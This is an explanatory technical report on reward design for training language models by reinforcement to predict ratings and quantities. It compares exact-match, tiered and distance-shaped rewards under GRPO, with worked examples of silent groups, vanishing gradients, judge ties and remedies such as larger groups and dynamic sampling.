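# Continuous and discrete rewards for training language models to predict ratings and quantities

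## How is a language model trained by reinforcement to predict a rating?

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a model tries something, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it most visibly for mathematics and programming, where a simple check can settle whether an answer is right. The same methods can teach a model to predict a quantity, such as the grade a teacher gave an essay, the score viewers gave a photograph, or the number of minutes a train will run late. These predictions can be wrong by a little or a lot, so the designer of the reward has to decide whether the size of the error should count. The model may receive a reward only for the exact number, a reward that falls in a few steps as the error grows, or one that falls smoothly. The choice affects how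 much the model can learn from each attempt, and sometimes which number it learns to give.

Researchers have set up this task in much the same way across studies. The model reads an item, reasons in ordinary text, writes a score, and receives one reward after the last word. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Score Prediction*, trained a model to read a student essay and its scoring guidelines, write feedback, and then give the score. Their data come from ASAP, a public collection of 12,978 student essays that human raters marked on scales as short as 0 to 3 and as long as 0 to 60. *Q-Ponder* (2025) uses the same approach for image quality, with one part of the reward for putting the reasoning inside the right tags and another for the accuracy of the score. *Evaluating the Expressive Appropriateness of Speech in Rich Contexts* (2026) uses it to rate how well a speaker's delivery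 fits the situation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, trained automated judges, which read another model's answer and predict the grade it deserves. In each study, every training item has a recorded value, called the gold rating, and the reward depends on how the model's score compares with it.

### Two things that go by the name of an integer reward

In the systems above, the model outputs an integer, and a few lines of code compare it with the gold rating to compute the reward. The simplest reward is exact match, which is 1 if the two numbers are equal and 0 otherwise.

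When the model being trained writes something that has no gold rating, such as an answer to an open question, a second language model, the judge, can grade it, and the grade serves as the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a baseline like this, Direct-Likert, in which the judge grades each response from 1 to 10 and training uses the grade rescaled to between 0 and 1. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) instructs the judge to give a single integer from 1 to 10 for overall quality compared with a reference response. *ActReview* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews, collects an integer from 1 to 5 for each of several requirements and combines them by weight. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), the training code averages the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so the reward can fall between two grades, such as 3 and 4.

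A rating can be the model's own prediction or a judge's grade of the model's output. On a scale of 1 to 5, a prediction of 3 for an essay with a gold rating of 4 is off by one, and so is a prediction of 5. A judge's grade of 3 rescales to a reward of 0.5, and a grade of 5 would always be better. Rewarding accurate predictions teaches the model to match recorded ratings, while rewarding high grades teaches it to produce whatever the judge grades highly. Jin and colleagues used both at once, adding to their score reward a second one from a judge that checked the written feedback against 166 yes-or-no items. A judge trained to match gold ratings can also later give grades that serve as rewards. The size of an error is well defined only when the model predicts a rating, and the choice between all-or-nothing and distance-scaled rewards is clearest in that setting.

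### Why not just show the model the right answers?

An alternative to reinforcement is supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model an input and a target text and raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in that text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), Lambert contrasts this with reinforcement, which scores whole responses and so can also train a model to avoid some responses.

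Rating datasets usually record the score but not the reasoning behind it, so most of the target text for supervised training is missing. When Jin and colleagues searched the official ASAP materials for essays with a teacher's feedback attached, they found 92 and kept 50. With reinforcement, the model writes the missing reasoning itself, and the reward favours reasoning that leads to an accurate score. Zhang and colleagues cite this ability to rank reasoning as an advantage over TRACT, a supervised method that also has the model generate its own reasoning but treats every generated chain as correct.

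A second reason to use reinforcement is that the usual supervised loss treats the digits of a rating as unrelated labels, so if the true rating is 5, 4 counts as no better a prediction than 1. The speech-rating work added reinforcement partly to account for the distance between the predicted and true ratings. This reason is weaker, because some supervised losses also account for distance (TRACT uses one) and an exact-match reward does not.

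There is modest evidence that reinforcement helps, but it does not fit well with the idea that the gain comes from reasoning. Jin and colleagues measured agreement with human raters by quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that reaches 1 for perfect agreement and penalises errors by the square of their size. Supervised training reached 0.784 and reinforcement on the score alone reached 0.802, against an estimate of 0.805 for a single human rater. When they removed the written feedback from the reinforced model's output, on one of their five data splits, agreement fell only from 0.8043 to 0.8036. The supervised model, which also gave a bare score, reached 0.7853 on that split, so nearly all of the gain remained without any written reasoning. The feedback itself got worse under the score-only reward, satisfying 70% of the judge's items at the start of training and 56% at the end. *A Unified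 Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026), by contrast, reports higher win rates for feedback from its reinforced models than from their supervised counterparts. Reinforcement can improve reasoning without demonstrations, but whether it does seems to depend on the reward.

### From a reward to a change in the model

The model being trained is usually called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the answers it may give. A rollout is one sampled answer, along with any reasoning before it.

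Suppose an item has a gold rating of 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the policy tends to rate it too low. Averaged over all the reasoning it might write, the policy outputs 1 with probability 0.20, 2 with probability 0.50, 3 with probability 0.25 and 4 with probability 0.05, and it never outputs 5. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over everything the policy might produce. Under the exact-match reward, this average is the probability of outputting 4, so it starts at 0.05.

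To raise it, the training algorithm needs to know which way to move the model's weights, and here there is an obstacle. The code that compares a printed score with a gold rating has no slope with respect to the weights. The way round is to differentiate the probabilities and leave the reward alone. Write $x$ for the item, $c$ for the reasoning, $y$ for the score, $r$ for the reward and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with weights $\theta$. The expected reward $J$ on this item is a sum over possible rollouts, and its gradient is

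$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{c,y} r\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(c,y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c,y\mid x)\,\big].$$

The second step uses the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ to turn the sum into an average over the policy's own rollouts, which one can estimate by sampling. This estimator is known as REINFORCE. Moving the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ makes the sampled rollout more likely, and $r$ sets how far to move them. The derivation assumes that the reward does not itself depend on the weights, which is true of any reward computed from the printed score alone.

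In this raw form the method is noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1, a wrong rollout contributes nothing to the gradient, and wrong answers become less likely only because the probabilities must add up to one. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward on this item, from the reward to get the advantage. A positive advantage makes a rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Lambert shows that a baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer leaves the average gradient unchanged and can make individual estimates much less noisy.

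### GRPO: the group supplies the baseline

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, the older standard algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, which has to be trained alongside it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and most of the work on rating prediction uses it. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same item, computes their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and gives rollout $i$ the advantage

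$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The group's mean reward is the baseline, and dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard items on a common scale. When every rollout earns the same reward, the formula divides zero by zero. Implementations then set the advantages to zero, so the group's rewards contribute nothing to the update. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and Jin and colleagues used groups of 8.

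Suppose the harsh policy produces eight rollouts that end in 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1. This draw is slightly lucky, since the policy outputs 4 only one time in twenty. Under the exact-match reward, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331.

| Prediction | Policy's probability | Rollouts in the group | Exact-match reward | Advantage of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | −0.38 |
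| 2 | 0.50 | 4 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | +2.65 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

(Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation gives −0.35 and +2.47.) The two rollouts that predicted 3 get the same downward push as the one that predicted 1.

Every token in a rollout is assigned that rollout's advantage, including the reasoning and the final digit. If the rollout that predicted 4 contained bad reasoning and reached the right number by chance, the update would still make all of that reasoning more likely. Two further terms keep the policy from moving too far at once. The first, taken from PPO, removes the incentive to change a token's probability once the ratio of new to old probability has left a narrow band around 1. The second penalizes drift from a frozen reference copy of the model. Many recent projects weaken or drop this penalty,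 and Jin and colleagues set it to zero.

Zhang and colleagues used a close relative, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, whose baseline for each rollout is the mean reward of the others. In the example the 4 has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1/7. Apart from a constant factor of 8/7, these are the GRPO values before the division by the standard deviation. (Zhang and colleagues then rescale and clip theirs.)

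### How finely and how often

Rewards differ in how finely they are graded, meaning how many different values they can take for different answers, and in when the model receives them, either once at the end or at every step of the reasoning. These two properties are separate but tend to be confused.

*DeepSeekMath* describes giving rewards either at the end of a response or after each reasoning step. In the step-level version, a trained reward model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge attaches each criterion to the step it concerns. The resulting adjustment applies only to that step's tokens and is added to the usual advantage for a correct final answer. Both step-level methods give the training algorithm information about where in a rollout something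 went right or wrong.

Finer grading changes how rollouts compare with each other, but not how often the model receives feedback. If the gold rating is 4 and the reward for predicting 3 goes up from 0 to 0.5, a prediction of 3 now scores higher than a prediction of 1. The model still receives one reward after the last token, and training still spreads the resulting advantage evenly over everything the model wrote. Frequent feedback can also be coarse, since a judge could mark every step pass or fail.

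The word "sparse" can describe how a reward grades answers or when it gives feedback. *Q-Ponder* uses it for rewards that give zero to any imperfect score. This report's usage is close to that, with "sparse" meaning that the reward rarely differs between sampled answers. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for final-answer rewards in mathematics that give no feedback on the path to the answer, which is largely a problem of timing. One of the paper's remedies nevertheless changes the grading. On hard problems, the model answers a chain of sub-questions before the main one, all in a single response, and earns partial credit for an unbroken run of correct answers from the start. If the first two of four answers are right and the next is wrong, the response earns 0.25 out of a possible 1. The model still receives the credit as one number at the end, so GRPO needs no alteration,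 because it accepts any single number as a reward.

The survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that rewards given only at the end of a response were enough for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to discover good strategies in mathematics and code. Rating prediction normally also gives the reward at the end, but unlike most mathematics problems, it has a meaningful distance between a wrong answer and the right one. A predicted 3 is closer to the teacher's opinion than a predicted 1, whereas a wrong solution to an equation is usually no better for being numerically close.

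## Why do exact-match and integer rewards give weak, unstable gradients?

A group whose rollouts all earn the same reward, called a silent group, provides no training signal for GRPO. Under the exact-match reward, most groups from the harsh policy are silent because none of their eight rollouts outputs a 4.

The rate of silent groups follows from the policy's chance of a hit. Let $p$ be the probability that one rollout earns a reward of 1. Since the $G$ rollouts are independent, all of them hit with probability $p^G$ and all of them miss with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

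$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$, the first term is negligible and the second is about 0.66, so about two thirds of the groups sampled for this item give no reward gradient. *ExTra* (2026) shows in a short lemma that only the penalty for drifting from the reference model, if the training uses one, can still change the weights in such a group. This penalty pulls the policy back towards where it started.

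*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. For groups of 8, the formula gives a silent rate of 44%, and drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. The silent rate may be higher or lower for rating tasks. Even a poor policy matches the exact rating fairly often on a scale of 0 to 3, but exact matches are rare on the 60-point scale used for some ASAP essays.

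A group also provides no gradient when all its answers are correct. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that such groups became steadily more common during training, which left fewer usable problems in each batch and made the gradient noisier. Liu and colleagues track the fraction of prompts whose rewards vary within the group, a measure that works for any numerical reward.

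### Small spread, small gradient

Sampling more outputs makes it less likely that a group gives no gradient because all its outputs happened to get the same reward, but the gradient can still be weak. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that the expected gradient for an input, averaged over everything the policy might output, is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of its reward is small.

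The reason is visible in the REINFORCE formula once the expected reward $J$ serves as the baseline:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - J)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c,y\mid x)\big].$$

Language models compute token probabilities with a function called softmax, which keeps $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ below a limit set by the length of the output and the sensitivity of the network. The gradient therefore cannot exceed that limit times the average size of $r - J$, and this average is never larger than the standard deviation. If all the likely answers earn about the same reward, $r - J$ is near zero for them, and the answers that earn something else are too rare to make up for it. The published theorem is

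$$\|\nabla_\theta J\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{STD}(r)^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the output length in tokens and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's raw scores respond to its weights. (The shortcut above gives the first power of the standard deviation, which is a little stronger when the spread is small. The conclusion is the same.) The bound does not depend on the expected reward itself, so a policy that is almost always wrong can get as little gradient as one that is almost always right.

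Supervised training gives a stronger gradient when the right answer is rare. Suppose a policy outputs only the score and gives the right one with probability $p$. The gradient of the expected exact-match reward is $\nabla p$, while the gradient of the supervised loss $-\log p$ is $-\nabla p / p$, which is $1/p$ times as large. At $p = 0.05$ the supervised gradient is twenty times as large, and the factor grows as $p$ falls.

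The experiments in the 2023 paper used models that are now very small, but one experiment is unusually close to rating prediction. The first experiments used PPO to train GPT-2 and T5-base on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the seven, many inputs had low reward with almost no spread. On one of these three, NarrativeQA, the initial spread of an input's reward had a correlation of 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning changed that reward, compared with 0.05 for supervised training.

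An all-or-nothing reward can stall training even when the problem is not that the policy never sampled a good answer. Razin and colleagues showed this on tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the expected gradient exactly, without sampling. One was STS-B, a set of sentence pairs with similarity ratings from 0 to 5, which they rounded to six values. The reward was 1 for the correct rating and −1 for any other. They had first trained a small BERT model so that, for some pairs, it put almost all its probability on ratings that would later count as wrong. On those pairs, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients, while supervised training reached one quickly.

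Taking larger optimiser steps does not help much. The experiments used Adam, which rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so inputs with little spread in reward still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. On NarrativeQA, a higher learning rate, a higher sampling temperature and a bonus for varied outputs all failed to raise the training reward above the default of 0.10. A supervised phase before reinforcement learning raised it to 0.54. A shorter supervised phase, with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps, was enough to reach 96% of the reward that the full phase gave.

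In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to learned rewards. They trained Pythia-2.8B with several reward models, including one that ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them all nearly the same score. Training with this perfectly accurate model raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models whose scores varied more. Across the rewards they tried, the initial variance correlated at 0.98 with the early gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the early gain in the true reward. These correlations rest on a handful of reward functions, and the advantage of more varied scores was speed. With longer training on an imperfect reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

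The paper also proves that the same reward can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. For example, the exact-match reward has variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a match. This is 0.0475 for the harsh policy, which matches 5% of the time, and 0.25 for a policy that matches half the time, so the reward is least informative when the policy has the most to learn.

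### One lucky answer

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which looks like a direct cure for small spread. Bay and Yearick worked out what the division does for rewards of 0 and 1. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ rollouts hit. The mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, so each hit has an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each miss one of $-k/(G\sigma)$. Write $\bar s_+$ for the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the hits and $\bar s_-$ for its average over the misses. The group's update is then

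$$g = \frac{1}{G}\left[k\,\frac{G-k}{G\sigma}\,\bar s_+ - (G-k)\,\frac{k}{G\sigma}\,\bar s_-\right] = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-),$$

because $k(G-k)/G^2$ equals $\sigma^2$. Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The step still shrinks with $\sigma$ after the division. Without the division, as in the variant Dr. GRPO, it shrinks with $\sigma^2$, so dividing softens the effect and does not remove it. The identity is exact for the first update after sampling, leaving aside clipping and the reference penalty. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) gives a bound of the same form, a constant times $\sigma$, for rewards of +1 and −1.

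For the running example, the possible groups look like this.

| Hits in the group of 8 | Probability | Step size $\sigma$ | Advantage of a hit | Advantage of a miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 66.3% | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 27.9% | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 5.1% | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.48 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.04% | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

Five in six of the groups that give any gradient contain exactly one hit. Its advantage of +2.65 equals the seven negative advantages combined in magnitude, so a single rollout carries half of the weight in the update. The step size is two thirds of the maximum, but the direction is unreliable because $\bar s_+$ is an average over one answer, and the update reinforces whatever reasoning that answer contained, sound or not. The next group for the same item will probably give no gradient, so a correction may take a long time.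 The misses don't improve the direction, since they all get the same negative advantage. A reward that fell with distance would distinguish near misses from distant ones.

Mathematics training offers some evidence that rewarding lucky guesses does harm. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on one problem at a time, using ten problems at each of three difficulty levels. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. The hard ones, which the starting model had failed in all eight attempts, had erratic effects, and many sharply reduced accuracy, sometimes to below its starting level. One of the harmful examples was a geometry problem for which the model was rewarded for writing "40" with no working. Lucky guesses should be more common in rating prediction, where a rollout that guesses at random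 among five grades is right a fifth of the time.

### When a judge's grades tie

Integer grades from a judge can give gradients as weak and unstable as those from a 0 or 1 reward, even though they allow finer distinctions. If a rollout receives grade $j$ with probability $q_j$, all $G$ rollouts in a group receive the same grade, and so provide no learning signal, with probability $\sum_j q_j^G$. The earlier formula is the two-grade case. A scale of 1 to 10 therefore helps only if the judge uses its range. If a judge gives 7 to 95% of the policy's answers, at least 66% of groups of eight provide no signal, as many as with the exact-match reward. If seven answers get a 7 and one gets an 8, GRPO's normalisation again produces advantages of −0.38 and +2.65, but here the one-point difference may be noise in the judge.

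In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) measured how often such ties happen, using LunarLander, a simulated task in which a program lands a small spacecraft. Two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 2,046 short descriptions of what the lander did from 0 to 10. In a separate test, they ranked the descriptions within a group, with ties allowed. Yu compared their judgements with the task's own reward on 6,792 pairs, counting a tie as half right.

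| Judge | Pairs with equal scores | Accuracy when scoring | Accuracy when ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flash-Lite | 47% | 0.571 | 0.643 |
| Flash | 50% | 0.553 | 0.657 |

The stronger judge was better at ranking but worse at scoring. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so two of the eleven grades covered almost half the descriptions. Its rankings tied on only 2.7% of pairs. Ties explain only part of its poor scoring accuracy. If half the pairs tied and each tie counted as half right, the judge must have been right on about 61% of the pairs it scored differently, which is still below its accuracy when ranking.

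Ranking breaks ties but doesn't always add information. When two outcomes had nearly equal true rewards, both judges were close to chance in every format. Yu also trained a lander on Flash-Lite's rankings, with the added requirement that it come down on the left half of the pad. In the first pilot, every run crashed in every episode, because early training consists almost entirely of crashes and the descriptions left out the speeds that distinguish a near-landing from a violent impact. With fuller descriptions, all five runs learned to finish on the left, but only 27% of episodes ended in a landing, versus 92% when the comparisons were error-free. The judge was right 53% of the time on crashes of nearly equal quality.

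Yu's analysis suggests that errors confined to near-ties add noise to the update without biasing its average. This noise matters less if the group also contains clear differences, but groups often lack them early in training. The tie rates may not carry over to other material, since descriptions of a lander are very different from essays and some of the judges' apparent errors were reasonable readings of the stated goal, but the mechanism requires only a judge that favours a few grades.

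### Remedies that leave the reward alone

The simplest remedy is a larger group. For the running example, the silent rate falls from 66% with 8 rollouts to 44% with 16, 19% with 32 and 4% with 64. Bay and Yearick also computed how large a group must be before its average update reaches 95% of what an unlimited group would give. An item that the policy gets right half the time needs 11 rollouts, while one it gets right 5% of the time needs 69 and reaches only 54% with the usual 8. Sampling compute grows in proportion to group size, so using one size for all items wastes rollouts on some and gives others too few. *Reinforce-Ada (2025)* instead gives harder prompts more samples. No group size helps if the policy never produces the right answer. The harsh policy never outputs 5, so an essay with a gold rating of 5 would be silent at any group size. On Big-Math, 11% of problems were either never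 solved or always solved in 64 attempts.

A second approach is to discard silent groups, as in the dynamic sampling that *DAPO* introduced. The trainer samples groups for more prompts than it needs, keeps those with $0 < k < G$, and continues until the batch is full. Adding this as the last of several changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. *DAPO* reports that total training time hardly changed, since the model needed fewer steps. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods over a fixed 1,000 steps on a much smaller model, and there DAPO used considerably more compute than GRPO, with 905 GPU hours against 528 and 192 seconds of sampling per step against 104. The two results are compatible because the first is about the time to reach a given score and the second is about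 the time to complete a given number of steps.

Dynamic sampling does not always help. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that it held back accuracy after about step 75, and attributes this to the filter removing a prompt's correct responses and leaving the inferior ones. That does not match DAPO's published rule, which keeps or drops whole groups, so the result is more useful as a warning than as an explanation. *Reinforce-Ada* argues more persuasively that filtering with a fixed group size discards hard prompts most of the time, which biases training towards prompts of medium difficulty. Filtering also does not solve the lucky-hit problem. For items like the running example, the trainer would sample about three groups for each one it kept, and five in six of the kept groups would still depend on a single hit.

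Zhao and colleagues avoid sampling groups that would be discarded by predicting each prompt's difficulty first. A small BERT model, trained alongside the policy, estimates the policy's chance of success on each prompt. After 100 warm-up steps without filtering, the trainer samples only prompts with estimates between 0.2 and 0.8. This method took 530 GPU hours, almost the same as plain GRPO, and raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 37.9% to 39.4%. Full DAPO reached 39.8%, and replacing only its dynamic sampling with the predictor gave 40.3% with less compute. For a larger model, the gains over GRPO ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 points depending on the training data.

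The difficulty study that found harm from lucky hits also supports this kind of selection, since training on easy and medium problems together beat training on the full set. Those results come from mathematics, where a model may learn little from problems far beyond its ability. In rating prediction, however, a low hit rate can mean that the policy is consistently one or two grades too harsh, which is the error that training should correct. At a hit rate of 0.05, the running example would fall outside the band, and the trainer would skip it until training on other items had made a 4 more likely.

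## What changes when the reward falls with distance from the true value?

Under a distance reward, two wrong answers get different rewards if one is closer to the true value. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement training, recommends rewards that take a range of values over pass-or-fail ones because a group of answers can then produce a gradient even if none is correct. The reward formula determines how strong that gradient is and which answers it favours.

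Let $e$ be the absolute error, so $e = 1$ for a prediction of 3 or 5 when the gold rating is 4. The linear and squared forms below assume a scale of 1 to 5, where the largest possible error is 4.

| Form | Reward | Far from the target | Close to the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 1 if $e = 0$, otherwise 0 | Always 0 | Missing by one earns nothing |
| Tolerance band | 1 if $e < d$, otherwise 0 | Always 0 | All answers in the band tie |
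| Tiered | 1, 0.5 or 0 for $e = 0$, 1, or 2 and more | 0 from two grades off | One step down per grade |
| Linear | $1 - e/4$ | Keeps falling to the end of the scale | Same slope as everywhere else |
| Squared | $1 - e^2/16$ | Falls faster and faster | Almost flat |
| Shaped within a tolerance | $\max(0,\ 1-(e/d)^a)$ | 0 from $d$ outwards | Flat or steep, depending on $a$ |
| Gaussian | $\exp(-e^2/2s^2)$ | Approaches 0 without reaching it | Flat, then steepest at $e = s$ |
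| Exponential | $\exp(-e/s)$ | Approaches 0 without reaching it | Steepest at the target itself |
| Negative error | $-e$ or $-e^2$ | Falls without limit | Like linear or squared |

Most of these rewards are special cases of the shaped reward. *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (Fang, Zha and Di, 2025) used the shaped reward to train models that read New York transit alerts and predict how many minutes a disruption will last. With $d = 4$, an exponent $a$ of 1 gives the linear reward and an exponent of 2 gives the squared one. As $a$ grows without limit, the reward approaches the tolerance band, and on an integer scale a band with $d = 1$ is the same as exact match. The tiered reward is the linear reward with $d = 2$ instead of 4, which gives 1 for a hit, 0.5 for one grade off and 0 beyond that.

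The exponent $a$ controls which improvements raise the reward most. At $a = 1$, reducing the error from 3 to 2 raises the reward as much as reducing it from 1 to 0. At $a = 2$, it raises the reward five times as much. When $a$ is below 1, the reduction from 1 to 0 raises the reward more. The forms also favour different answers when the true value is uncertain.

Other papers use differently shaped rewards. *Guiding Perception-Reasoning Closer to Human in Blind Image Quality Assessment* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses half a cosine wave, which is flat at the target, steepest halfway out and flat again where it reaches zero. *World2VLM* (2026) gives full reward for small errors in a distance or an angle, a linearly decreasing reward for larger errors, and no reward for the largest. *FairJudge* (2026) trains a judge to give integer scores, using a reward that falls linearly with the error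 until it reaches zero. *Ranking-aware Reinforcement Learning for Ordinal Ranking* (Hao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of $(1 - e/2d)^2$ when the error $e$ is at most $d$, and 0 otherwise. This reward drops from 0.25 to 0 at $d$, so the rewards for two almost identical predictions on either side of that limit differ by a quarter of the full reward.

### The near-miss penalty

The group in the running example contains one 4, two 3s, four 2s and one 1, and the gold rating is 4. The table below shows the advantages that GRPO's formula gives under each reward. The last column shows the chance that a group of eight from the same harsh policy gives no training signal.

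| Reward | Advantage of the 4 | Each 3 | Each 2 | The 1 | Silent groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 66% |
| Tolerance band, $d = 2$ | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 5.8% |
| Tiered | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 5.8% |
| Linear | +1.90 | +0.73 | −0.44 | −1.60 | 0.4% |
| Squared | +1.28 | +0.90 | −0.24 | −2.13 | 0.4% |
| Gaussian, $s = 0.5$ | +2.60 | −0.07 | −0.49 | −0.49 | 0.4% |

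An exact-match reward penalizes a near miss as much as a wild error whenever another answer in the group is correct. This is the near-miss penalty. In this group, the answer 3 receives a larger total penalty than the answer 1 because there are two 3s. The penalty grows as the policy improves, reaching −1.00 for each miss when half the group is correct.

Under the tiered, linear and squared rewards, the near misses score above the group's average, so they become more likely. The linear and squared rewards also separate the 2s from the 1, whereas both earn 0 under the tiered reward. The squared reward puts the most weight on the outlier. The 1 gets an advantage of −2.13, while the 3s get almost three quarters of the 4's advantage. The squared reward is therefore better at eliminating large errors than at turning a 3 into a 4.

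The Gaussian row shows that a smooth formula can behave almost like exact match. Its width comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), who trained a model in *RadReason* to score six kinds of error in a radiology report and wanted nearly correct scores to receive more reward than completely wrong ones. With $s = 0.5$, however, a prediction that is off by one receives a reward of only 0.14, and one that is off by two receives 0.0003. On a scale with whole-number steps, the reward for a near miss is still slightly below average. Doubling $s$ to 1 would raise the near miss's advantage to +0.80. How well a near miss does depends on the width of the curve relative to the spacing of the possible answers.

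If the true rating is 4 and only exact hits count, a 3 is as wrong as a 1, and an exact-match reward correctly treats them the same. Partial credit for the 3 may still help, because reasoning that ends in 3 probably has more in common with reasoning that ends in 4 than reasoning that ends in 1 does, so strengthening it helps the policy find the 4. This is plausible for an essay, where a grader who gives a 3 has noticed most of the same strengths as one who gives a 4. It is less plausible if the policy guessed the 3, but a distance reward strengthens that guess too.

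### Why fewer groups are silent

When a group from the harsh policy contains no 4, a linear reward can still be higher for some wrong answers than for others. If the group contains two 3s, five 2s and a 1, the 3s get an advantage of +1.46 each, the 2s get −0.21 and the 1 gets −1.88. This moves the policy towards 3, which may bring it closer to outputting 4.

This policy never outputs 5, so its four possible answers all have different errors and earn different linear rewards. A group is silent only if all eight answers are the same, which happens with probability

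$$0.20^8 + 0.50^8 + 0.25^8 + 0.05^8 \approx 0.004.$$

Nearly all of this comes from groups of eight 2s. The tiered reward has a higher rate, $0.70^8$ or 5.8%, because any mixture of 1s and 2s also gives no training signal. The tolerance band has the same rate for the same reason, but it also gives a 3 and a 4 the same reward, so once the policy has moved into the band, the reward doesn't move it toward the exact rating.

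*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists several properties that a reward for GRPO should have, including non-zero variance whenever answers differ in quality. A reward that is flat over some range of errors lacks this property there. Exact match gives all wrong answers the same reward, the band has one reward for all answers inside it and another for all answers outside it, and the shaped reward is constant beyond $d$. All the forms also give a 3 and a 5 the same reward when the true value is 4, so a group split between them provides no training signal, even though its errors are in opposite directions.

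A low silent rate can also overstate the signal. Under the Gaussian with $s = 0.5$, a group of seven 2s and one 1 is not silent, but the standard deviation of its rewards is only about 0.0001. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator of the advantage to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is also 0.0001, it roughly halves the advantages.

The training algorithm can discard some of the information that a graded reward provides. Fang and colleagues combined their shaped reward with DAPO's dynamic sampling, and their version of the sampling rule keeps a group only if some of its answers are within the tolerance and some are outside. As written, the rule discards groups whose answers are all within the tolerance, even though their shaped rewards vary. Those groups could teach the policy to be more precise on items where it is already close.

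### A policy that always gives the same answer

A distance reward helps only where sampled answers differ. Suppose an essay has a gold rating of 4, and the policy outputs 3 with probability 0.97 and 1, 2 and 4 with probability 0.01 each. All eight answers are then 3 in $0.97^8$, or 78%, of groups, and these groups give no training signal under any reward. Under exact match, every group without a 4 gives no signal, which is $0.99^8$, or 92%, of groups. A group of malformed outputs that all receive the same penalty also gives no signal, and *PowerAtlas* (2026) gives this as a reason to teach a model the output format by supervised training first.

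The fall from 92% to 78% also helps less than it appears to. The additional active groups contain a 1 or a 2 but no 4, so 3 is the best answer in them and the linear reward makes it more likely. This teaches the policy to avoid two answers it almost never gives, and slightly reinforces its habitual error of answering 3. The policy can learn that 4 is better than 3 only from groups that contain a 4, and just under 8% of groups do, whichever reward the trainer uses. The additional groups are more useful for the harsh policy, because they mostly compare 3s with 2s, and making 3 more likely improves that policy.

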